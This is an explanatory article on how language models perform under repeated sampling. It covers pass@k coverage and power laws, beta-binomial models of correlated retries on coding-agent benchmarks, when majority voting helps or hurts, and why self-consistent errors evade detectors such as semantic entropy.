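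A small example gives the idea. Suppose a benchmark consists of four equal groups of tasks, with success rates of 0.5, 0.05, 0.005 and 0.0005. The table gives the share of each group that the model has solved:

| Attempts per task | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| θ = 0.05 | 5% | 40% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| θ = 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% | 100% |
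| θ = 0.0005 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| All tasks | 14% | 36% | 61% | 85% | 99.8% |

Each group goes from mostly unsolved to almost entirely solved within about two columns. The groups do this at different numbers of attempts, so total coverage rises by 15 to 25 points with every tenfold increase in attempts. Because there are only four groups, the rise ends at 10,000 attempts. A power law would continue past that point only if there were more tasks with ever smaller success rates.

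Schaeffer and colleagues show that if the density of success rates θ near zero is proportional to θᵇ⁻¹ for some positive b, then −log(pass@k) follows a power law, falling in proportion to k⁻ᵇ for large k. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. Once coverage is high, −log(pass@k) is nearly equal to the share of tasks still unsolved, so b determines how quickly that share shrinks. Halving it takes twice as many attempts when b = 1 and 16 times as many when b = 0.25.

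They checked the explanation on Brown and colleagues' logs of Pythia models attempting 128 mathematics problems, and on Hughes and colleagues' logs of repeated attempts to jailbreak models, or get them to comply with harmful requests, using 159 prompts. Success on each problem or prompt followed the exponential curve, while for most models the average across problems or prompts followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B. Attacks on it eventually succeeded with every prompt, so no group of prompts had success rates near zero, and the average rose faster than any power law.

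Schaeffer and colleagues use the same reasoning to forecast coverage. They fit a distribution to the tasks' success rates and calculate pass@k from it, rather than extending the coverage curve. In tests on synthetic data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error of the estimate by about a factor of ten. However, a task with θ well below 1/N will usually have no successes in N attempts. The method uses the number of tasks with no successes but has to assume how their success rates are distributed, so the forecast will be too high if many of them have θ = 0.

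### What each failure implies about the next attempt

For a handful of attempts, a model with two parameters is often enough. The beta distribution is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β. If success rates follow it, the number of successes on a task follows a beta-binomial distribution, and the two parameters determine the average and the correlation:

s = α/(α+β) and ρ = 1/(α+β+1).

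When α and β are both below 1, the curve is U-shaped, with most tasks near 0 or near 1. This fits a model that nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others.

After r failures on a task, the distribution of its θ is again a beta distribution, with β+r in place of β. The probability that the next attempt succeeds is therefore

**P(success | r failures) = α/(α+β+r) = s(1−ρ)/[1+(r−1)ρ].**

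After one failure (r = 1), a retry succeeds with probability (1−ρ)s, as shown earlier. Each further failure adds 1 to the denominator α+β+r, so the next attempt becomes more likely to fail.

This rise doesn't depend on the beta distribution. Huang shows that if the success rates of the tasks still unsolved have average μ and variance V, one more failure lowers the average to μ − V/(1−μ). In the set with half the tasks at 0.9 and half at 0.1, the first failure lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.16/0.5 = 0.18, as before. The average stops falling only when all the remaining tasks have the same success rate.

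The beta-binomial also produces a power law. Bay and Yearick show that, for large n, the share of tasks still unsolved after n attempts falls in proportion to n⁻ᵅ. This agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' condition because the density of a beta distribution near zero is proportional to θᵅ⁻¹.

### Four attempts by a coding agent

Huang analysed released runs of OpenHands, a software agent, powered by GPT-5. The agent had attempted each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, four times. For each task, Huang took every possible order of the four runs, stopped each sequence at the first success, and averaged the results. For completion rates, this gives the same values as the unbiased estimator.

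| Attempts allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 59.7% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 70.0% |
| Beta-binomial fitted to the first two | 59.7% | 66.1% | 69.2% | 71.2% |
| Independent attempts | 59.7% | 83.8% | 93.5% | 97.4% |
| Last attempt fails, if all earlier ones failed | 40% | 84% | 93% | 95% |
| Cost per additional completion | $0.70 | $3.02 | $6.96 | $10.14 |

The first attempt left 40.3% of the tasks unsolved, and the second solved a further 6.4% of all tasks. A retry therefore solved 6.4/40.3 = 15.9% of the remaining tasks and failed on 84%. The same calculation gives the other failure rates in the table, and reliability analysts convert rates of this kind into dependence levels.

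The fit uses only the first two completion figures. Setting (1−ρ)s equal to 0.159 with s = 0.597 gives ρ = 0.73, and hence α = 0.22 and β = 0.15. The fitted model then predicts 71.2% completion after four attempts, 1.2 points above the observed figure. That is a difference of six tasks out of 500, which could be due to chance. The formula that assumes independent attempts is 27 points too high, because it gives a 2.6% chance of four failures in a row, while the agent failed all four attempts on 30% of the tasks.

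The four completion figures imply that the agent solved about 230 tasks in all four runs and 150 in none. Almost all the benefit of retrying comes from the remaining tasks, about 120, which had mixed results. The agent may be able to solve some of the 150 tasks (30%) that it failed in every run, because a task with θ = 0.2 has a 41% chance of four failures.

As easy tasks drop out, each additional completion costs more, mainly because the number of attempts needed per success rose from fewer than two to about 21. The price per attempt changed little, from about $0.42 on average over all the tasks to about $0.48 on tasks that had already failed. Average cost per completed task rose only from $0.70 to $1.32, but each completion from the fourth attempt cost $10.14. Someone deciding whether to allow a fourth attempt should compare that figure with the value of a completed task.

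Huang found that allowing more attempts also raised the cost per completion in two other collections of runs. Across 12 combinations of coding agent, model and settings, the median increase with four attempts was 77%. For four versions of Claude and GPT-5.2 on customer-service tasks, the median was 24%. There would have been no increase if every task had been equally hard and every attempt had cost the same.

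Retries can fix a much larger share of failures with newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on SRE-Bench, where models must work out how a program functions without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four, much like GPT-5 on the coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%. The extra attempts solved about 93% of the tasks it first failed, compared with 29% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fitting a beta-binomial to each model's two scores gives a ρ of about 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21 for GPT-6 Astra, so there seem to be few tasks that the newer model cannot solve. Even so, GPT-6 Astra left 0.8% of the tasks unsolved, about 40 times the 0.02% expected if its attempts were independent.

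### How far the fitted model can be trusted

Predicting results for four attempts from results for two is a short extrapolation. If the coding agent's fit holds much further out, its completion rate rises very slowly. With α = 0.22, halving the unsolved share takes about 25 times as many attempts, so going from 71% to 86% completion would take about 100 attempts.

The log for Llama-3-8B on competition mathematics is long enough to test this kind of extrapolation. A beta-binomial with that model's s of 0.27 and ρ of 0.48 predicts about 79% coverage after 100 attempts and 94.5% after 10,000. Llama-3-8B actually reached 82.9% and 98.4%. The fitted curve slightly overestimated coverage for the coding agent, but here it underestimated coverage, predicting more than three times as many unsolved problems after 10,000 attempts as there actually were. Coverage at large k depends on the few tasks with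 success rates near zero, and two parameters that fit most of the tasks may not fit those.

### Retrying a task or moving to another

A user with many tasks and a limited number of attempts will often do better to try a new task than to retry a failed one. In the OpenHands data, first attempts succeed 60% of the time, and second attempts at failed tasks succeed 16% of the time. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) compares a policy of retrying each task until it succeeds with one of moving a task to the back of the queue after each failed attempt.

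Retrying each task until it is solved can stall on very hard tasks. A task with success rate θ takes 1/θ attempts on average, so the average over all tasks is E[1/θ]. This average is infinite when the exponent of the power law is below 1, which Meir and colleagues describe as the common case for language models. Very hard tasks are rare, but each one uses so many attempts that the number of tasks solved grows more slowly than the budget. Moving on after every failure makes the number solved grow in proportion to the budget, given a large pool of tasks. Meir and colleagues prove that this is the best policy for any distribution of success rates, as long as the attempts are independent and nobody knows in advance which tasks are hard. In their experiments on code, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and software issues, moving on solved more tasks with the same budget.

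For someone who needs one particular task done, the relevant figure is the 84% chance that the second attempt fails too, not this result.

### Tasks that never yield

Some tasks may have θ = 0 for a given model. If their share of the set is π₀, coverage approaches 1 − π₀ as the number of attempts grows. Under the beta-binomial, coverage approaches 1 because every task has some chance of success. In practice, θ = 0 is hard to distinguish from a very small θ.

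Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried to estimate this limit for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so a lucky guess almost never counts as a success. On easier benchmarks with short numerical answers, some of the successes among 10,000 samples could be luck. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in the benchmark's first three difficulty tiers:

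| Runs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Gain from the last doubling (points) | | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

If attempts were independent, coverage would have reached 94% after eight runs. The gains also shrank by roughly one point with each doubling of the number of runs, so coverage rose more slowly than in the steady climb that Brown and colleagues had often seen. Epoch AI extended the trend and estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. A beta-binomial fitted to the first two figures predicts 51% to 52% after 32 runs, about five points more than GPT-5 achieved, which supports the idea that a large group of problems has θ at or near zero.

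As a check, Epoch AI picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each. GPT-5 solved none of them. If all ten had θ = 0.01, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be less than one in 20,000, so the unsolved problems are generally not ones that GPT-5 solves once in a hundred tries. Much smaller success rates remain possible. In Epoch AI's example, the model gets each of a problem's ten steps right half the time, so θ is 1/1,024 and the model would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem. If all ten problems were like that, 1,000 failures would still happen 38% of the time.

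Pooling these runs with those of other models and agents raised the total solved to 165 problems, or 57%. GPT-5's 32 runs contributed only one problem that no other run had solved. Epoch AI estimated that the share solved by the whole pool would level off below 70%. After allowing for faults in up to 10% of the problems, it concluded that the models of the time probably could not solve about 20% of them.

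The allowance for faults was much too small. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that a grading fault, found in January 2026, had affected a problem in the benchmark's hardest tier. Regrading the stored answers showed that five model configurations had solved it. On 11 May, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. The changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected problems and five removed ones in the three tiers that GPT-5 had attempted. Together they make up 43% of the original 300 problems, which included ten public ones.

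These errors make the estimated limit for GPT-5 unreliable, since a wrong answer key can make a solvable problem look like one with θ = 0. GPT-5 had solved 134 of the 290 problems. If the faults were spread evenly over solved and unsolved problems, it had also solved about 46% of the sound ones. If every faulty problem was among the unsolved ones, it had solved about 134 of 162 sound problems, or 83%. The true figure is probably in between, because a model can sometimes produce the expected answer to a faulty problem, but less often than to a sound one. Running GPT-5 another 32 times on the corrected set would give a much better estimate.

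Later models have scored well above the 70% estimated for the whole pool. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the corrected version, with similar rankings, and that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) says that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. According to henry's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved.

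These scores do not show what GPT-5 could have solved with more attempts, because each model has its own θ on each problem. A later model may routinely solve a task that its predecessor failed hundreds of times. When every retry by the same model fails, the task may be beyond that model or the checker may be wrong, and more retries cannot show which.

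## When does a majority vote among samples help, and when does it hurt?

A majority vote among samples from one model helps on questions where the right answer is the model's most common answer, and hurts on questions where a wrong answer is more common. Extra samples strengthen both effects. In most published tests, average accuracy under voting rises as samples are added and then levels off, often well below the share of questions that the model gets right in at least one sample.

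### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced voting among samples under the name self-consistency. They prompted a model to write out its reasoning before answering, sampled many responses and returned the most common final answer. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even very different ones, tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones scatter over many answers.

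In early tests on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a majority vote among 40 samples. Voting raised its scores on five other arithmetic sets by 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points. The much weaker UL2-20B improved only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the response's probability under the model, adjusted for length. With this weighting, PaLM-540B scored 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than with a simple count, because it assigned similar adjusted probabilities to nearly all its responses.

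Majority voting works only when software can tell whether two answers are the same, as with numbers or multiple-choice letters. It also relies on wrong answers differing from one another, and how much they differ varies from question to question.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual mathematical argument for voting comes from jury theorems, the first of which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*). Condorcet's theorem concerns a group that chooses between two options, such as guilty and innocent, by majority vote. If each voter is right with the same probability p above one half, and the voters are independent, a larger group is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. With p = 0.6, the majority is right 65% of the time with 3 voters, 75% with 11, and 98% with 101.

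*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that if an odd number n of independent votes are each right with probability p > ½, the majority is right with probability at least 1 − exp[−2n(p−½)²]. By the same reasoning, if p < ½, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong as n grows.

Samples from one model are independent only for a fixed question, so p must be that question's own success rate θ, which may be below one half even if the average s is well above it. Bay and Yearick show that for two-option questions, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches the share of questions with θ above one half as the number of samples grows. (A question with θ exactly one half is still answered correctly half the time.) If 60% of questions have θ = 0.85 and 40% have θ = 0.4, then s = 0.67, and applying Condorcet's theorem with p = 0.67 would predict near-perfect accuracy for a very large vote. Such a vote gets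 only 60% of the questions right, compared with 67% for a single sample.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) argue that human voters also notoriously violate independence. They prove, from weaker premises, that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. Even that conclusion can fail for samples from one model, as the example shows.

### Two questions with the same success rate

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. Suppose a model has a 35% chance of answering each of two questions correctly. On the first question, its errors are spread across three wrong answers, with probabilities of 25%, 20% and 20%. On the second, they are concentrated on one wrong answer, with probabilities of 45%, 10% and 10%. The table gives the chance that the vote picks the right answer for different numbers of samples, with ties broken at random.

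| Samples | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one sample is right (either question) | 35% | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Vote is right, errors scattered | 35% | 49% | 89% | 100% |
| Vote is right, errors concentrated | 35% | 35% | 13% | under 0.1% |

For both questions, ten samples almost always include the right answer, so a user with a checker would do equally well on either. Without a checker, a large vote gives the right answer to the first question and a wrong answer to the second. The harm on the second question appears only with larger votes. A vote among ten samples does about as well as a single sample, because the two leading answers are only ten points apart and chance still decides many small votes.

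As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the vote converges to the modal answer, the one the model gives most often. The vote's accuracy on a single question therefore approaches either 1 or 0, unless the top answers are exactly tied. Bay and Yearick prove that its average accuracy over a benchmark approaches the share of questions whose modal answer is right, a limit they call the modal ceiling.

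How quickly a vote settles depends on the margin between the two leading answers. For questions with several possible answers, Aksu derives a bound in which the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a vote with half the margin needs about four times as many samples.

A user can save samples by stopping once one answer has a clear lead. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) stops when a statistical test indicates that the leading answer is very likely the modal answer, the one the model gives most often. With gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, an average of three samples per problem matched the accuracy of a fixed ten, and an average of about ten matched a fixed hundred. Stopping early can't correct a modal answer that is wrong.

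### The gap between coverage and voting

Bay and Yearick measured both quantities on released logs, including the 10,000-sample Llama-3 logs that Brown and colleagues collected:

| Model | Benchmark | One sample | Vote | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K, 10,000 samples | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | GSM8K, 10,000 samples | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH-500, 256 samples | 27% | 45% | 88% |

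Majority voting helped all three models, but it sometimes returned a wrong answer even when at least one sample was correct. This happened on about one in eight GSM8K problems for Llama-3-8B and on 43% for Llama-3.2-1B. Voting accuracy for Llama-3.2-1B had levelled off by about 64 samples, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, kept rising.

The Llama-3.2-1B log also shows how much voting helps when errors scatter. The model answered only 20% of the problems correctly in more than half of its samples, yet its vote was right on 45%. More than half of the problems the vote got right were ones that a single sample usually gets wrong. Wang and colleagues' premise held on those problems, but the most common answer was wrong on most of the others.

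### Pass/fail records are not enough

You can't predict how a vote would do from a log that records only whether each sample was right. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which a log holds 20 responses to one question, eight of them right, and the vote is among nine responses chosen at random. If all 12 wrong responses agree, the vote is right 20.5% of the time. If all 12 differ, it is right 97.8% of the time, because two matching right answers are then enough to win.

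These two cases are the extremes. Gui and colleagues prove that for any log of this kind, accuracy is lowest when all the errors agree and highest when they are spread as evenly as possible. Limiting the number of possible answers narrows the range of possible accuracies, since 12 errors on a four-option question can't all differ. If the log keeps the count of each answer, you can calculate the exact average accuracy over all possible subsets without simulation.

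Developers who plan to vote should therefore keep the answers as well as the grades.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Voting can help a benchmark score at first and lower it later, because questions move towards their limits at different speeds. In the set where 60% of two-option questions have θ = 0.85 and 40% have θ = 0.4, accuracy changes as follows:

| Votes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 101 | Limit |
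|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with θ = 0.85 | 85% | 94% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Questions with θ = 0.4 | 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| Whole set | 67% | 70% | 71% | 70% | 61% | 60% |
| Condorcet's theorem with p = 0.67 | 67% | 75% | 80% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

Single-sample accuracy on the easier questions is far above 50%, so a few votes capture most of the possible gain. On the harder questions it is just below 50%, so their losses build up slowly and continue long after the gains have run out. A small vote can therefore exceed the modal ceiling, which is the limit for large votes. The best vote here has five samples and scores 11 points above that ceiling.

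Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found this pattern in GPT-3.5. On 500 questions that ask whether evidence supports a claim, its accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls increased from 2 to 1,000. GPT-3.5 answered one easy question correctly 67% of the time. On one hard question, it gave the right answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so a vote among many samples always failed.

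For a two-option set in which a share α of questions has success rate p₁ above one half and the rest have p₂ below it, Chen and colleagues also derive the best number of votes when accuracy rises and then falls:

K* = 2 ln[α(2p₁−1) / ((1−α)(1−2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1−p₂) / (p₁(1−p₁))]

For the set in the table, the formula gives 5.2, which agrees with the peak at five. The formula requires an estimate of how the success rates vary, which was obtained by sampling a small number of questions repeatedly.

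Accuracy can also fall before it rises, if success rates on the easy questions are only slightly above 50% and those on the hard ones are far below it. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) classifies every curve that voting on two-option questions can produce. A question with success rate θ and one with 1−θ cancel exactly for any odd number of votes, so the shape of the curve depends on the questions that remain after such pairs are removed. An early gain or loss may therefore reverse as more votes are added.

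### Questions that voting makes worse

Average accuracy can rise even when voting hurts most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled two small models 64 times on each of the 198 four-option questions in GPQA-Diamond. The comparison is between the expected accuracy of one sample and that of a 64-sample vote:

| Model | One sample | Vote among 64 | Questions on which the vote did worse |
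|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

The gains from voting are larger than the losses. A question with θ = 0.2 can lose at most 20 points, while one with θ = 0.4 can gain up to 60 if the right answer is already the most common. The largest gains in the experiment were 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama, and the largest losses were 47 and 46. Voting should therefore still give a small expected benefit on a question drawn at random from the test, even though it lowers the chance of success on most questions.

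These rates apply to weak models on a hard test, and Llama-3-8B's single-sample accuracy is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Voting can do little harm on questions a model nearly always gets right. Bahuguna estimates that choosing the best number of votes for each question could add 10 to 12 points to Qwen's single-sample accuracy, but this requires knowing which questions the vote will get wrong.

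### Stronger models

Voting helps many reasoning models. Komiyama and colleagues collected at least 80 answers per problem from 11 open-weight models on four mathematics and science benchmarks, and report that accuracy generally increased with the number of votes. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that a reasoning mode made wrong answers coincide more often, which can hurt voting, but also left fewer questions that a vote could get wrong.

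Voting can add little when a model already answers almost every question correctly. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and sampled five answers to each question. On the 77 questions of a recently released test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each missed two questions on the first sample and DeepSeek-R1 missed one. Voting corrected none of these five errors, but it did correct two of Claude Opus 4's five. Ku reports that the frontier models' few errors recurred in all five samples and concludes that such errors are deterministic, which can't be true of the two that voting corrected.

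A larger set of 1,037 older LSAT questions gives a different picture. The counts below follow from the accuracies that Ku reports:

| Model | Wrong on first sample | Corrected by the vote | Made wrong by the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30 | 13 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 14 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30 | 9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 428 | 98 | 58 |

Voting corrected nearly two-thirds of GPT-5's first-sample errors, though this raised its accuracy by only 1.7 points. The small distilled model gained 3.9 points with voting but made only 9% fewer errors. Many of GPT-5's errors on this set were therefore occasional slips, and a smaller group remained after the vote. The 18 corrections may overstate the benefit, because GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% with a single answer in three other runs on the same questions, compared with 99.0% for the vote.

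Voting has helped less on tasks in which models repeat an early mistake. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that a vote among three runs of an agent gained 0 to 2 points, because an early wrong action often committed the agent to a wrong path. Consistent mistakes made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's, and Llama gained the most from voting. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote among three Gemini runs scored 77.4%, compared with 78.5% for a single call. The runs shared misreadings, such as counting one person twice across two shots. The drop is small, and the best of the three runs scored 80.2%, so chance may explain part of it.

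### A test that needs two samples per question

A developer can find out whether voting helps by collecting many samples on questions with known answers. Liu shows that two samples per yes/no question are sometimes enough to tell whether three votes will beat one.

A vote among three samples is right with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, so its gain over a single sample is

3θ² − 2θ³ − θ = θ(1−θ)(2θ−1).

This is positive when θ is above one half and negative when it is below. The average gain over a set depends on the averages of θ, θ² and θ³. Two samples per question reveal the first two through s and ρ, but not the third. Liu works out the range of values that the third can take, and from it the smallest and largest possible gains. When s is above one half, three votes are certain to beat one exactly when

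**ρ < 1 − 1/(2s).**

At s = 0.8, the threshold is 0.375. Equivalently, questions on which exactly one of the two samples is right must be more than twice as common as questions on which both are wrong.

Two sets of 1,000 questions, both with s = 0.8, show how the test works. The ranges come from Liu's formulas and do not include the uncertainty from measuring only 1,000 questions.

| | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.6 |
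|---|---|---|
| Both samples right | 680 | 736 |
| Exactly one right | 240 | 128 |
| Both wrong | 80 | 136 |
| Accuracy with three votes | 82.4% to 88.4% | 77.7% to 85.4% |
| Accuracy with unlimited votes | 69% to 100% | 67% to 93% |

The first set passes, because 240 is more than twice 80. The second fails, so voting could raise or lower its accuracy. Two possible mixtures of questions in the second set have the same s and ρ but give opposite results. If 71% of the questions have θ = 1 and 29% have θ = 0.32, a majority vote among three samples lowers accuracy to 77.7%. If 87% have θ = 0.92 and 13% have θ = 0, the same vote raises accuracy to 85.4%.

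Passing the test does not guarantee that a vote among more samples will help. In the first set, a vote among three samples must help, but the accuracy of a very large vote could still be as low as 69%, because many questions might have success rates just below one half.

Since s can't exceed 1, the threshold is never above 0.5. Many values of ρ measured on real logs are higher, so sets with those values would fail the test at any average success rate. The guarantee also applies to questions with more than two possible answers, only one of them correct, because a right answer with more than half the votes always wins. Failing the test is less informative for such questions, since the right answer can win with fewer votes when the errors are spread over several wrong answers.

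Liu tried the test on two yes/no tasks, judging whether two questions are duplicates and whether a sentence answers a question. In two settings chosen in advance, the samples gave lower bounds on the gain of 0.70 and 0.72 points at 95% confidence. With a third sample for each of 1,024 questions per setting, the actual gains were 3.2 and 4.7 points.

Two samples per question can also be enough to rule out a large benefit, because three votes can't change accuracy by more than half the rate at which two samples disagree. Two samples from Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 0.2 disagreed on about 0.6% of the sentence questions, so three votes could add at most 0.46 points, allowing for sampling error. Models with more varied answers can gain enough from voting to overtake a model that does better with one sample. On the same task, Phi-4-mini at a temperature of 2 was 0.86 points behind Llama 3.1-8B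 at a temperature of 0.2 with one sample each, but 1.04 points ahead with five votes each.

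## Why does a model repeat the same wrong answer, and can agreement reveal it?

A model repeats a wrong answer when it assigns that answer most of the probability, and drawing more samples only confirms which answer the model is most likely to give. Agreement among samples is still some evidence that an answer is correct, but the strength of that evidence varies greatly between models and between kinds of question.

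### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call such mistakes self-consistent errors. For each question, they took a model's greedy answer and 15 samples at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong greedy answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples matched it in meaning, and as an inconsistent error otherwise. Two answers matched if a language-inference model classified each as implying the other.

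A wrong answer rarely appears in all 15 samples unless its probability is very high. This happens 3.5% of the time for an answer with probability 0.8, compared with 46% at 0.95 and 86% at 0.99. A lower temperature also makes more errors unanimous, so counts from studies with different settings are only roughly comparable.

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors on trivia and science questions in nine Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. The larger models were right more often, but resampling can expose a smaller share of their mistakes.

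Repeated errors are also common in newer models. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 761 multiple-choice questions, and the model answered 229 of them wrongly. On 93 of those (41%), ten further samples at temperature 1.0 all gave the same wrong answer. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, asking each question in its original form and in three altered forms, such as paraphrases or translations. The paper scored agreement among the four answers from 0 to 1, and 60% of the wrong answers had a score of at least 0.8. On multiple-choice questions, a score that high means all four answers matched, because one different answer lowers it to 0.59.

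### Why semantic entropy misses them

Many error detectors rely on disagreement. The best known is semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p_c log p_c.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia. If six answers name Sydney, three Canberra and one Melbourne, the entropy is 0.90. If all ten name Sydney, the entropy is 0, the same as if all ten named Canberra.

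Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Tan and colleagues tested several detectors on four models and two sets of questions, once with only inconsistent errors and once with only self-consistent ones:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
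|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of the model's internal activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe combined with a probe of a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Among the methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors, but it fell below chance on self-consistent errors in six of the eight tests. A detector can do worse than guessing here because correct answers sometimes vary. If every error has zero entropy and 10% of correct answers have nonzero entropy, then comparing an error with a correct answer gives a tie 90% of the time and ranks the correct answer as more likely to be wrong the other 10%, so the AUROC is 0.45.

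Much of this failure follows from the definition, since Tan and colleagues selected the errors for being unanimous. The result for token probabilities is almost as predictable, because an answer that appears every time usually consists of high-probability tokens. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict errors from a model's activations. Its decline is more informative, because even the activations contained less evidence of the repeated mistakes.

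Semantic entropy can also do badly on errors that were not selected for agreement. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested it on seven data sets, usually with ten samples per question. Its AUROC for GPT-5.4 ranged from 0.48 to 0.62. For between 39% and 99% of the questions with false answers, depending on the data set, all the samples fell into one group, so the entropy was zero. The 99% comes from summaries of financial texts and probably overstates how often the model repeated itself. A related measure that uses degrees of similarity instead of fixed groups reached an AUROC of 0.75 on GPT-5.4's summaries, so the grouping had hidden some useful variation.

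A score based on token probabilities did better for GPT-5.4 on every data set, with AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.81. However, between 21% and 56% of the false answers with zero entropy scored as more certain than the typical correct answer. Ganesh and Shokri (2026) conclude more generally in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that existing techniques detect consistency and not correctness.

### A second model as a detector

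As a remedy, Tan and colleagues have a different model process the question and response once. They train a separate probe to predict errors from this second model's activations, then take a weighted average of the two models' probe scores, with the weight chosen on validation data.

The idea of adding a second model came from finding that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Adding the second model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors by an average of 0.06, or 0.08 when the probes were trained on a different set of questions. The gain is useful, but self-consistent errors remain harder to detect than inconsistent ones.

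A larger second model helped more. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, the original model's probe scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the score to 0.845, and adding the 70-billion-parameter version instead raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weight on the original model's probe was zero. The method requires labelled answers and access to activations, so users of a closed model can probe the second model but not the one that produced the answer.

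### Ding's audit of GPT-4.1

Zhang, Tang and colleagues studied wrong majorities using GPT-4.1 answers from a broader audit of agreement as a sign of confidence. In that audit, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed the full collection of 265,000 samples from three sizes of GPT-4.1 on GPQA-Diamond and AIME. Ding compared the share of samples that gave the most common answer with whether that answer was right.

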